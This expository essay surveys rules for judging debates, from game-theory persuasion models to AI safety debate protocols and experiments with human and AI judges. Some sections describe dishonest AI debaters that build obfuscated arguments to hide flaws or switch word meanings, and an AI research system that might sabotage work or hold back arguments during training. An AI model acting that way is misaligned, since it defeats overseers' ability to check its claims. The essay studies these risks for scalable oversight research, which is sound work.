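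Real judges also respond to how a party presents its theory. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the debaters had the same story facts, but the researchers rewrote one side's speeches in some debates to make them longer, add jargon, include logical fallacies or emphasise what the judge had heard first. Together, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may matter less. Among the people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. The study did not test whether telling judges to focus on physical evidence would make them more accurate.

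## Rules for picking the winner

A judge who has time to hear only a few facts can announce in advance which ones will win the debate. This rule changes which facts the parties choose to show her, so she can make fewer mistakes than a judge who waits to see the facts and takes them at face value.

Suppose a client wants to hire a roofer only if the roofer's last two jobs scored at least 50 out of 100 on average. All scores are equally likely, the two scores are independent, and each roofer may show the client only one. A client who treats that score as the roofer's average hires anyone who shows 50 or more, and misjudges 25% of roofers. Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, solve a problem of this form and find that the best rule is to hire only roofers who show at least about 67. The client then turns away some qualified roofers, such as one with two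 scores of 60, but misjudges only 17% overall.

The bar is higher because roofers show their better score. If that score is 60, the other is between 0 and 60, and reaches the 40 needed for a good average only a third of the time. If the better score is 67, the chance is one half.

Taking statements at face value can also make a judge too suspicious. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a TV producer wants a guest with firm political views. Of 100 candidates, 20 are hawks, 20 are doves, 30 are pretenders who can talk like either, and 30 have no views and stay silent. When a candidate talks like a dove, the producer reasons that 20 doves and 30 pretenders could have said the same, and says no. She turns down hawks for the same reason, counting the same 30 pretenders a second time, and so misses all 40 good guests. If she instead promises to invite anyone who talks like a hawk or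 a dove, her only mistakes are inviting the 30 pretenders.

### Five points and time for two

The five-point version of the roof dispute shows how much the choice of rule can matter. The side with at least three points should win, but the judge only has time to hear two in total, so she can't ask the contractor for three.

If only the contractor speaks and any two points are enough, it wins whenever it deserves to, but also in the 10 combinations where it has exactly two points. The judge is therefore wrong in 10 of the 32 combinations. A judge who is sceptical after seeing the two points makes the same 10 mistakes as a naive one, because both conclude that the contractor probably deserves to win. The naive judge thinks there is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one of the other three points favours it too. The sceptical judge reasons that the contractor could show two points in 26 combinations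 and deserves to win in 16 of them, or 62%.

The judge does better by grouping points one to three together and points four and five together, then requiring two good points from the same group. A contractor with three good points always has two in the same group, so it never loses when it should win. A contractor with exactly two good points wrongly wins if both are in the same group, which happens in four combinations. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule for a single speaker makes fewer than four mistakes.

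Letting both parties speak at the same time is slightly worse. Under one such rule, the five points are arranged in a circle, with point five next to point one, and the client wins if its point is next to the contractor's. If the contractor has only points one and two, the client can beat point one with point five, or point two with point three, but has to guess which one the contractor will raise. In 10 combinations both sides can only guess, and the wrong side wins half the time. That makes five mistakes on average, the fewest possible when the parties speak at once.

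The best procedure has the contractor speak first and the client reply. This table gives the rule:

| Contractor shows | Client wins only by showing |
|---|---|
| Point 1 | Point 2 |
| Point 2 | Point 3 or 5 |
| Point 3 | Point 4 |
| Point 4 | Point 2 or 5 |
| Point 5 | Point 1 or 4 |

Suppose points two, four and five favour the contractor, who should therefore win. The contractor can win by opening with point four, because the client could answer it only with point two or five, and both favour the contractor. Opening with point two would fail, because the client could answer with point three.

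Now suppose only points two and five favour the contractor. The client can answer point two with point three, and point five with point one or four, so the client wins, which is the correct result.

The rule picks the wrong winner for three combinations of points. The contractor wrongly wins when it has only points one and two, or only points three and four. It wrongly loses when it has points one, three and five, because the client can answer each of them.

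No other rule for this procedure makes fewer mistakes. An opening point wins only if the contractor also holds every point that would defeat it, so any rule is equivalent to a list of at most five sets of points, where the contractor wins by holding every point in at least one set. A set of one point would cause at least five mistakes. A set of two causes one mistake, when the contractor has only those two points, but correctly lets the contractor win in three of the 10 three-point combinations. A set of three covers only one of those 10. With two pairs on the list, the five sets cover at most nine of the 10, so the rule makes at least three mistakes in total. With one pair they cover at most seven, for at least four mistakes, and with no pairs they miss at least five. Three or more pairs cause at least three mistakes on their own.

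### Why a reply depends on what it answers

Under this rule, the contractor wins if the contractor opens with point one and the client answers with point three, and also wins if the two points are swapped. Neither point succeeds as an answer to the other, although all five carry equal weight. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule for two points has pairs like this.

The reason is that the judge also learns from what the client did not show. The winning reply to point one is point two, so a client who answers with point three has in effect admitted that point two favours the contractor. The contractor then has two points and needs only one of the remaining two, so it has a 75% chance of deserving to win. If the client answers with point two, the judge can also infer that the client had a winning reply to every point the contractor could have opened with. Only five combinations fit,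 and the contractor deserves to win in one of them.

People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, against an opponent who had just shown that it had worsened in Bangkok. The students could cite an improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Of 38 students, half chose Manila, and no more than 21% chose any other city. When the opponent cited Amsterdam instead, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels.

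The students might have thought that education in nearby cities tends to rise or fall together, so another question used the days of the week. An expert had reported which of two TV channels was better on each weekday, and the opponent had cited Tuesday. Of 58 students, 69% thought Wednesday was a better reply than Thursday. In a similar question about a band, about 66% preferred to answer praise for one musician by criticising the musician standing next to him. These are small surveys of students at one university, and Glazer and Rubinstein wanted more research before treating the pattern as established. The students also only chose replies and did not judge a debate.

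### Rules that people can remember

Hardly anyone could remember the reply table during a debate. Glazer and Rubinstein expect real debates to use rules that people can state in ordinary words, and they work out how much less accurate such rules are. Suppose the five points are statements from five witnesses, and the rule can refer to the witnesses only by a feature that everyone recognises.

| Feature | A best rule for the client's reply | Mistakes in 32 |
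|---|---|---|
| Three men and two women | Answer a man with a man and a woman with a woman | 7 |
| Two married couples and a single person | Answer a married witness with that witness's spouse (the single witness never wins for the contractor) | 6 |
| Five people standing in a line | Answer with someone standing next to the witness | 5 |
| Five people of different rank | Answer with someone of higher rank | 10 |

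All of these are worse than letting only the contractor present two witnesses of the same sex, which results in four mistakes. So in this model, the client's right to reply is worth having only if the rule can be complicated enough to use it well.

### When the judge can check one claim

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) considers a single party who describes two facts to a judge who has time to check only one. Choosing at random which fact to check can help. Suppose two witnesses each give a date for the phone call within a ten-day period, all 100 pairs of dates are equally likely, and the contractor should win if the dates differ. One date gives the judge no information about whether the two match, but she can ask the contractor to state both, toss a coin to choose a witness, and find for the contractor if that witness confirms the stated date.

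A contractor whose witnesses disagree can tell the truth and win. In the 10 pairs where the dates match, the contractor has to misstate one date to win, and the judge catches the lie half the time. She therefore makes five mistakes in 100 on average. If she can't choose at random whom to ask, the best rule makes nine mistakes in 100.

A random check also means that the judge never needs to be wrong with probability above 1/3. Let d be the share of claims that deserve to win. A judge who refuses every claim is wrong with probability d. A judge who checks one of the two facts at random accepts every deserving claim and at most half of the others, so she is wrong with probability at most (1 − d)/2. Both figures are 1/3 when d is 1/3, and at least one is below 1/3 for any other d.

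Two rules can be equally accurate and still treat the contractor very differently. In another of their examples, the contractor deserves to win in nine of 25 equally likely cases, and two rules each make eight mistakes. One makes all eight in the contractor's favour, so the contractor wins 17 times on average. The other makes four in each direction, so the contractor wins nine times. A judge with a high standard of proof would prefer the second rule.

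Burdea and colleagues tested this kind of checking with 192 people in a laboratory. In each of 30 rounds, a sender saw two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and told a receiver what they were. The sender earned a point if the receiver accepted the hand. The receiver earned a point for accepting a hand that added up to at least 11 or rejecting a lower one. In half the sessions the receiver chose which card to look at, and in the other half the sender chose which card to show.

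In theory, the receiver does equally well whoever chooses the card, and in both cases should accept only hands with a card of 7 or more. That rule is right for 66 of the 81 possible hands, or 81.5%. Receivers were right 78.2% of the time when they chose the card and 76.7% when the sender did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But senders who could choose showed their higher card 96% of the time when claiming a good hand, while receivers who could choose checked the higher claim only 65% of the time.

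Receivers could decide each hand as they liked, but they would have done better with a fixed rule. Under this rule, they would accept only when the sender claimed a good hand and the card was 7 or more. When receivers chose the card, they would also check the higher claim and reject any hand with a false claim. Against the claims senders actually made, receivers using this rule would have been right 82.2% of the time when senders chose the card and 84.8% when receivers did, both within 1% of the best possible score against those senders. But nobody told the senders about this rule. Some of them admitted to having a bad hand, and they might have stopped if they had known exactly what it took to win.

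### Counting arguments the judge never hears

Large disputes may involve dozens of relevant facts on each side. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) consider a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage increases have usually coincided with higher or lower economic productivity. She believes that 32 of the 40 past increases point one way and eight the other, but she doesn't know which way the 32 point. Two economists who disagree about raising the wage know all 40 cases. She has time to check four cases from each, and an economist who submits a case that points against their own side loses at once.

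Both economists can easily find four good cases, so she learns nothing from the eight cases at face value. But the economist with 32 cases has far more ways to choose four. Heckett and Conitzer suggest that she could announce, for example, that she will be more impressed by countries with seven-letter names. The number of letters has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more cases is more likely to have some that fit.

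They measure a rule by the judge's expected loss:

error = Σ P(s) × d(s) × w(s), added up over every scenario s.

P(s) is the probability of scenario s, d(s) is the judge's loss if the wrong side wins in s, and w(s) is the probability that the wrong side wins in s when both parties play as well as they can. If every wrong verdict causes the same loss, say 1, the error is the probability that the wrong side wins.

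One way to reward the side with more cases is to announce a random ranking of everything each side could submit. Whoever submits the higher-ranked item wins, so each economist submits their highest-ranked item. Every item the two economists have between them is equally likely to rank highest. If each submits a single case, the side with eight cases wrongly beats the side with 32 with probability 8/(32 + 8), or 20%.

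The rule works much better if the politician ranks sets of four cases. The weaker side can make 70 sets from its eight cases, while the stronger side can make 35,960 from its 32, so the weaker side now wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. The stronger side has four times as many cases but about 514 times as many sets, and the politician still checks just eight cases.

If the economists also know which cases the other has, Heckett and Conitzer can do better still. For each economist, the politician highlights about one in 220 of the possible sets at random. A highlighted set beats one that is not highlighted. For each pair of highlighted sets, one from each economist, she tosses a coin beforehand to decide which would win and announces all the results. If neither economist submits a highlighted set, a coin toss decides the debate.

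On average, the stronger side has about 162 highlighted sets and the weaker side has 0.3. If the weaker side has one, each of the stronger side's sets has an even chance of beating it, so the stronger side almost certainly has one that does. If the weaker side has two, the stronger side looks for a set that beats both, and about a quarter of its sets do. Heckett and Conitzer calculate that the wrong side wins at most 0.0035% of the time.

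These examples follow from general bounds. Suppose the side that should win always has at least m possible submissions and the other side has at most n. A random ranking has an error of at most n/(m + n), even if neither side knows what the other could submit. If both sides do know, the smallest possible error falls faster than any fixed power of n/m as m/n grows. Heckett and Conitzer show that this can't be guaranteed in general without that knowledge, by constructing a debate in which every rule has an error of at least n/(2m).

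That debate can be played with rock, paper and scissors. Suppose the side that should lose holds one of the three at random, and the side that should win holds only the one that beats it. The usual rules of the game then always pick the right winner. If the side that should win instead holds all three and can't see what the other side holds, it has more options, but it can no longer infer the other side's item from its own. Every possible rule then picks the wrong winner at least one time in six.

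Finding a perfect rule can be very hard, even when finding one with a small error is easy. Given a full list of scenarios and possible submissions, a computer can calculate a particular rule's error in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the list's length. Deciding whether a rule with zero error exists is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no method can do it in polynomial time for every debate. Heckett and Conitzer prove this by turning logical formulas into debates, so that a debate has a perfect rule exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. The size of the list can also be a problem. The minimum-wage example has 200 historical periods to choose from, so its full table of verdicts has about 65 million rows and as many columns.

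### Whether these rules would work in practice

Everything so far depends on the parties believing that the judge will follow her rule, which is easiest when she has no reason to break it. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that if one party presents evidence and the judge can only accept or refuse, a best rule always has an equilibrium in which she is content to follow it after hearing the evidence. The reply table also has such an equilibrium. But the debate has another natural equilibrium, in which each party shows the first point it can and the judge makes seven mistakes, so announcing the table in advance is still useful.

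With three possible verdicts, the judge may be tempted to break the rule she announced. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a client promised a contractor $1,300 and a 60% chance that the client promised $700. A contractor promised $700 has a text message that proves it, while one promised $1,300 has no evidence. The judge counts a correct award as a gain of 1, a wrong award as a loss of 1 and no award as 0. Her best rule is to award $700 to a contractor who shows the message and nothing to one who doesn't. Every contractor with the message then shows it, so a silent contractor must have been promised $1,300, and she will want to award that amount. But if contractors expect her to do so, those with the message will hide it.

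A judge using the random ranking has no such temptation, as long as both sides have submitted their best sets, because the higher-ranked set is more likely to come from the side with more cases. But if the economists suspect that a vivid story about one country will sway her, they will submit their most vivid cases instead, and she will learn little from the ranking. Debates with several turns are harder still, because the judge sees how the client answered the contractor's actual opening but not how it would have answered a different one. She therefore cannot enforce a rule that depends on both answers. Heckett and Conitzer leave open whether their error bounds hold under that restriction.

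The judge also has to know roughly how lopsided the evidence is. The ranking itself doesn't use this information, but its error depends on it heavily:

| Cases on each side | Error with one case each | Error with four cases each |
|---|---|---|
| 32 and 8 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 24 and 16 | 40% | 15% |
| 21 and 19 | 47.5% | 39% |

A politician who expects a split of 32 to eight may therefore trust a verdict that is little better than a coin toss. Highlighting requires her to know more, because she must decide how many sets to highlight. If she highlights too many, the weaker side will have so many highlighted sets that the stronger side may not have one that beats them all.

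A more basic problem is that the side with more cases may be wrong. Thirty-two increases followed by growth could all belong to the same worldwide boom, and one careful study of neighbouring regions might be better evidence than all of them. A party could also create more cases by splitting a 20-year period into two decades. The judge can prevent this by fixing the list of periods beforehand, but then the verdict depends on how she drew up the list. The side with more cases also has to search 35,960 sets to find its best one. This is easy with a computer, but if only one economist has a computer, the ranking partly measures who searched better.

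The parties may also refuse to accept a rule that looks arbitrary. An economist who loses because of the number of letters in a country's name will reasonably ask what that has to do with wages, and may suspect the rule was not neutral. Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany and Ireland all have seven letters, so the rule favours whichever side has more European cases. Drawing the ranking at random in public would remove that suspicion, but the politician could still tell the loser only that the other side's set ranked higher, which is not a reason connected with wages.

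## Checking only the disputed step of a long argument

A verdict is easier to explain to the loser if it rests on one particular mistake. Suppose a contractor bills a client for 1,000 items, and the two disagree about the total. The judge has no time to add up all the numbers, but she can ask the contractor to write a running total beside each item, and then ask the client to point to a line where the addition is wrong.

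The contractor claims $64,400, and the true total is $64,000. At line 611 the running total is $38,200. Line 612 adds $35, which should give $38,235, but the contractor writes $38,635. Every later total is $400 too high, although lines 613 to 1,000 all add correctly. The client points to line 612, the judge does one addition, and the contractor loses. If the judge had checked one line at random, she would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake.

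If the bill is right, the contractor wins whichever line the client points to. Theorists call this property completeness, meaning that a proponent with a true claim can win whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that an opponent can defeat a false claim whatever the proponent does. If the procedure involves chance, an honest proponent with a true claim must win with probability at least c, which is above 1/2, and a dishonest proponent with a false claim must win with probability at most s, which is below 1/2. For the bill, c = 1 and s = 0. With c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, a judge who runs the procedure 101 times and follows the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

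Both properties depend on the judge being able to add two numbers correctly and on the dispute being about the sum. If the contractor billed for a board that nobody fitted, every addition would be right, so the client would have no wrong step to point to.

The contractor can also avoid writing out 1,000 totals. It states the sum of each half of the bill, the client disputes one half, and the contractor splits that half the same way. After ten rounds, one item is left. If the total is wrong, the sum of at least one half must be wrong too, so the client can trace the mistake to a single item, provided the client can tell which half contains it each time.

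### Less work for the honest side and the judge

In the 2018 proposal for AI debate, the honest side might need unlimited computing power to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removed that requirement. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The proponent writes out the whole argument, as with the running totals, and the opponent picks one step to dispute. The number of questions that people have to answer stays the same however long the argument is.

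Some of those questions have no single right answer. In one of their examples, an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to decide whether a study has a clear flaw. The proponent states what share of people would see a flaw, say 75%. If the opponent objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and the proponent wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

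This version needs a stability condition. If the probability of each individual answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final conclusion must shift by less than Kδ, for some modest number K. Averaging 1,000 people's answers is stable in this sense, but checking whether an odd number of them said yes is not, because one changed answer reverses the result.

The number of human answers grows with K², so the method saves nothing once K reaches about the square root of T. Even when K = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million answers. The version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked by computer uses different constants, and a practical version could accept a rougher estimate, but the theorem alone does not guarantee a manageable number of answers.

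In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count how many bits of the debate the judge has to read. For a calculation made of s simple logical operations, she has to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which give the location of the disputed operation, its claimed result and its two inputs. That is about 23 bits for a million operations and 43 for a trillion.

She can't do much better, because a judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each location based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than 2^ℓ locations. If the right answer depends on a million input bits and she reads fewer than 20, there is at least one input bit she would never read, and changing it could change the right answer without changing her verdict. These results put no limit on the debaters' computing power or on how much they write.

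Both papers assume that the answer to the last small question is right. The 2024 paper also assumes that a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument, and leaves open what happens when people answer some questions wrongly.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Many arguments are too long to write out, so the debaters would have to split them round by round, as with the halves of the bill. The opponent then needs to know which part contains the flaw. Suppose a contractor claims that a roof is watertight because all 1,000 of its joints are sound. The client has seen water on the floor but cannot prove it, and neither party knows which joint leaks. If the client has to name the leaking joint, the contractor will almost certainly win.

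Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors smaller than some number X and none larger than X. A quick test shows that RSA-2048 is not prime, so both debaters know that one of the two claims is false. To say which, the honest debater would have to make progress on factoring the number, which is far harder than running the test.

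The judge cannot side with a debater just for saying "there is a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest debater can say that about a sound argument. If she checks one of the roof's 1,000 joints, she will probably find it sound even if another one leaks. If only one joint is bad, checking 100 gives her a 10% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that the RSA example would fool a judge, since the honest side could explain why its test is so much easier than finding the factors. They worried more about debates between people on physics problems, where they could construct such arguments for every question they had been studying. A debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. The debater ends up either defending something true or having a stock of plausible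 false claims to build on. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single small step.

The honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that anyone competent would have found a flaw if there were one. But experts often know this from having seen many similar problems, and they may be unable to break that experience into steps a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. The argument must be either short enough for her to find a single flaw or robust enough to fail only if it has many.

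The 2024 protocol avoids the problem by making the proponent write everything out. That limits it to arguments short enough to write.

### Putting a probability on each part

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) let the opponent express doubt without locating the flaw. The proponent, called the prover, splits the claim into sub-claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

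In the roof example, the client says that the roof has zero chance of being watertight because exactly one joint leaks, and that every joint is equally likely to be the one. Each joint is therefore 99.9% likely to be sound. These probabilities are consistent, and a contractor who doesn't know which joint leaks cannot profit on average by betting against any of them. The contractor would win 0.001 with probability 99.9% and lose 0.999 with probability 0.1%, for an average gain of zero.

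If the roof is sound, though, a dishonest client can give the same numbers. The honest contractor then gains only 0.001 from betting correctly, so the protocol also needs stability. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. Splitting the roof claim into joints gives a ρ of 1,000, because the answer about each joint can have just a 0.1% chance of being wrong while the conclusion about the whole roof is certain to be wrong.

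Later rounds have larger rewards, so an honest prover with a stable argument has a net gain once the opponent contradicts an earlier probability or a person checks the final probability. If the argument is unstable, the prover loses on average, even if the claim is true. Instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because the opponent can still defeat false claims.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the opponent needs only somewhat more computing power than the prover, but their bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. With ten sub-claims that factor is about a billion, so the prover has to split the claim into only a few parts at a time. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and the opponent's winning strategy depends on the prover's.

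The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### Choosing the step by lottery

The three also worked with Brown-Cohen on *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which replaces the probabilities with a random choice. Suppose the client owes for a new roof deck if more than half of the 90 old boards were rotten, and the contractor lists 60 as rotten. If the client owes nothing, at most 45 were rotten, so at least 15 of those 60 were sound. A client who picks one of the 60 at random then has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a sound board, even if the client knows nothing about them.

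If the contractor had claimed only 46 rotten boards, one false claim would change the result, and the chance could be as low as 1/46. The combining rule is the same, but the second argument is much more sensitive to error.

Fractional block sensitivity, again written ρ, measures this. Each sub-answer gets a weight, and the weights must add up to at least 1 in any set of sub-answers that would reverse the conclusion if all of them were wrong. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. With 60 rotten boards, each gets a weight of 1/15, so ρ = 4. With 46, each gets a weight of 1, so ρ = 46.

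The opponent can also use the weights to choose which sub-answer to challenge. Suppose the contractor's claim requires a genuine signature as well as the rotten boards. A forged signature alone would make the claim false, so the signature gets a weight of 1, and ρ rises to 5. The client should challenge the signature one time in five and otherwise pick one of the 60 boards at random. If the claim is false, the wrong sub-answers weigh at least 1 out of 5, so the client has at least a 20% chance of challenging a wrong one. If the client instead gave all 61 items an equal chance, a contractor who had a forged signature but told the truth about the boards would be caught only one time in 61.

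For longer arguments, the parties first agree on a maximum sensitivity ρ and on how sub-answers combine. At each of d levels, the proponent splits the current claim into parts and answers every part. The opponent then either shows that the split's sensitivity exceeds ρ, in which case the proponent loses, or draws one part at random for the next level. The judge checks only the claim at the last level. If the current claim is false, the drawn part is also false with probability at least 1/ρ, so one run catches a false original claim with probability at least ρ^−d.

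Suppose each claim has ten supporting parts and is true exactly when more than half of them are true, and the proponent says all ten are true. A false claim then has at least five false parts, so ρ = 2.

| Levels | Chance of catching a false claim in one run | Runs for a 99% chance | Questions at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/32, or 3.1% | 146 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 1/1,024, or 0.1% | 4,714 | 10 billion |

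The saving depends on ρ being well below the number of parts. If each claim had two parts and needed both, ρ would also be 2. There would be only 32 questions at the bottom after five levels and 1,024 after ten, so the judge would do better to check them all.

Honesty is a dominant strategy in this protocol, meaning that each party does best by being honest whatever the other does. An honest proponent always wins if the claim is true and the proponent can answer every part. An honest opponent has at least the stated chance of catching a false claim on every question, not just on average. But the incentive to be honest can be weak. If a contractor stands to gain $1,300 by lying and faces one run with ten levels, only a fine above about $1.33 million is certain to deter it. With five levels, the fine would have to exceed $40,300.

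A judge who makes occasional mistakes is a bigger problem, because her errors can make it hard to tell an honest proponent from a dishonest one. If she gets 1% of the bottom questions wrong, an honest proponent would lose about 47 of the 4,714 runs, and a dishonest one might lose only four or five more. Having several people answer each question would help if their mistakes were independent, but not if they all misunderstood it in the same way.

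The protocol is close to the best possible under its assumptions. For any method of checking, some set of rarely checked answers would reverse the conclusion. Being right 99% of the time therefore takes at least 0.98 × ρ^d checks, or 1,004 in the ten-level example. This count includes the opponent's checks, so it is consistent with the 1,000-line bill, where the client did hundreds of additions before the judge did one. The lower bound assumes that every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, that the bottom questions all differ, and that the only way to learn how a person would answer is to ask. To get by with fewer checks, a designer would need to know something about how human judgements work.

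### Doing without an opponent

Running this lottery requires no knowledge of the facts, so a trusted program could do it for the client. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, drop the opponent. They object that debate may unrealistically assume two AI systems of equal ability, one of which is truthful.

In Chen and colleagues' main setting, the conclusion stays the same even if a small share of the answers are wrong. If it can survive errors in 5% of them, a false conclusion requires more than 5% to be wrong, and a judge who checks 60 at random has at least a 95% chance of finding an error. She also needs a cryptographic protocol to confirm that the AI system combined the answers correctly, and the whole calculation has to be set out in advance. They acknowledge that no such method can work for every calculation that relies on outside answers. When one wrong answer out of a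 million can reverse the result, the judge needs someone who can find it.

### A safety argument built on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) ask what else would have to be true before a company could rely on such a protocol. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

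The argument has four parts: the system has learned to play debate well, playing well means giving mostly correct answers, this remains true once the system is deployed, and the company can tolerate the remaining mistakes. For the first part, developers would need evidence that the system did not hold back good arguments during training to avoid having them reinforced. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get that evidence. For the second, they relied on prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, along with stability and good answers from human judges. They say nobody can yet make a strong safety case this way.

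They also describe how the splitting can go wrong when a debater uses a word in one sense in one sub-claim and in another sense in the next. In the roof dispute, "the client agreed" might first mean that the client did not object when the contractor mentioned the timber, and later that the client promised to pay for it. A judge who sees only one of these statements cannot notice the switch. Cross-examination can help, because the opponent can question separate copies of an AI debater that do not know which part of the argument is under dispute. Prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination.

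### Splitting up a question of fairness

Buhl and colleagues limit their safety case to technical research and exclude questions that involve value judgements. Such questions are hard to split into smaller ones because the parties must agree beforehand on how the smaller answers combine. In the roof dispute, the parties could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the signed terms or the contractor's contribution should decide the outcome. The judge would then have no disputed fact to check. The parties could debate which consideration matters more, but they would need to agree on another rule for settling that.

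A small question about fairness may also have no right answer. Under the 2024 protocol, the answer could be the share of people who would call the payment fair. If that share is 60%, a debate could establish the figure, but someone would still have to assume that what most people call fair is fair.

Judging each part separately can also miss what is unfair about the whole. Suppose the contractor had charged the $1,300 as 26 extras of $50 each. A judge who saw only one of them might call it fair, but a judge who saw all 26 might think the contractor should have stopped to ask.

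The question is easier to split once the parties accept a standard. They might agree that an extra charge is fair if the work was necessary, the price was normal and the extras totaled no more than 10% of the contract price. The client could then challenge any of the three conditions, and the judge could check the last one with a single division, since $1,300 in extras is 6.5% of the $20,000 contract price.

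## Experiments with human and AI judges

The proofs about debate assume judges who follow their own rules and answer the last small question correctly. Real judges may do neither, so researchers have tested them. In a typical experiment, the judge gets a question with two possible answers, one of them marked correct in an answer key. Two debaters each argue for a different answer, and the researchers count how often the judge picks the correct one.

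A high count doesn't show that the debate helped, because the judge might have done just as well with a single informed adviser. Most studies therefore compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer unopposed. Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In the roof dispute, a coin toss would decide whether the judge hears from the contractor or the client, and she could then question that person.

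### Stories the judge could not read

In an early experiment, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took part in 413 sessions. The judges were always people, but the AI model GPT-4 did the arguing in 163 sessions. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Debaters and consultants could quote short passages, and the software highlighted exact quotations so that the judge knew they were real. On average, a debate between people revealed only 3.5% of the story.

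*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question and a similar quotation check, but all the debaters were AI models. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument and submitted the one that seemed most persuasive. In the final test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts, and AI models also judged.

The table shows how often judges picked the correct answer. Its first two rows come from Michael and colleagues' experiment and the other two from Khan and colleagues'.

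| Debaters or consultant | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 84% | 74% | about 50% |
| GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | about 50% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | AI model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Debate beat consultancy in three of the four rows. The exception is GPT-4, probably because it was a poor liar. When people acted as consultants for the wrong answer, they fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, judges picked the right one 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because they could tell it was lying. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people.

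Khan and colleagues tested the effect of skill by using stronger and weaker models and varying the number of drafts. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Skill helped debaters more when they had the correct answer, which supports Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. However, the developers had trained these models to be honest, and a good quotation could often settle the question. Models that lie more readily might do better on the wrong side.

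Picking the right answer is also an easier test than knowing how sure to be. Michael and colleagues asked judges for a probability and scored them by

log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. A judge who gives the correct answer 80% after three extra rounds scores −0.47, while one who says 50% at the outset scores −1. Judges of debates between people averaged −0.89. In the other three conditions the averages were between −1.16 and −1.24, so judges would have scored better by saying 50% and going home, although they picked the right answer at least 74% of the time. They lost points for the extra rounds and for confident mistakes. A judge who gives the correct answer only 5% loses more than four points.

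Michael and colleagues also read every session between people that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 debates and 25 consultancies. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got a dishonest consultant to reveal the key passage. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had not used the evidence well. Practice should help honest debaters use evidence better, but it would also help dishonest consultants hide it. In a third of the failed debates, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so nobody could answer the argument that had decided the verdict.

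Debate may have helped in these experiments mainly by bringing out passages the judge had not seen. According to Elasky and colleagues, its advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions that combine text with images, and found that debate's advantage depended on the task. When a weak AI judge could already see everything relevant, debate had little or no advantage over consultancy.

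### What the checked quotations added

Khan and colleagues tested verified facts most directly. They had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates with only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotations alone. The same pattern appeared in consultancy.

So this judge did worse when debaters could add free-form arguments to the quotations. Khan and colleagues still allowed arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read than a string of quotations.

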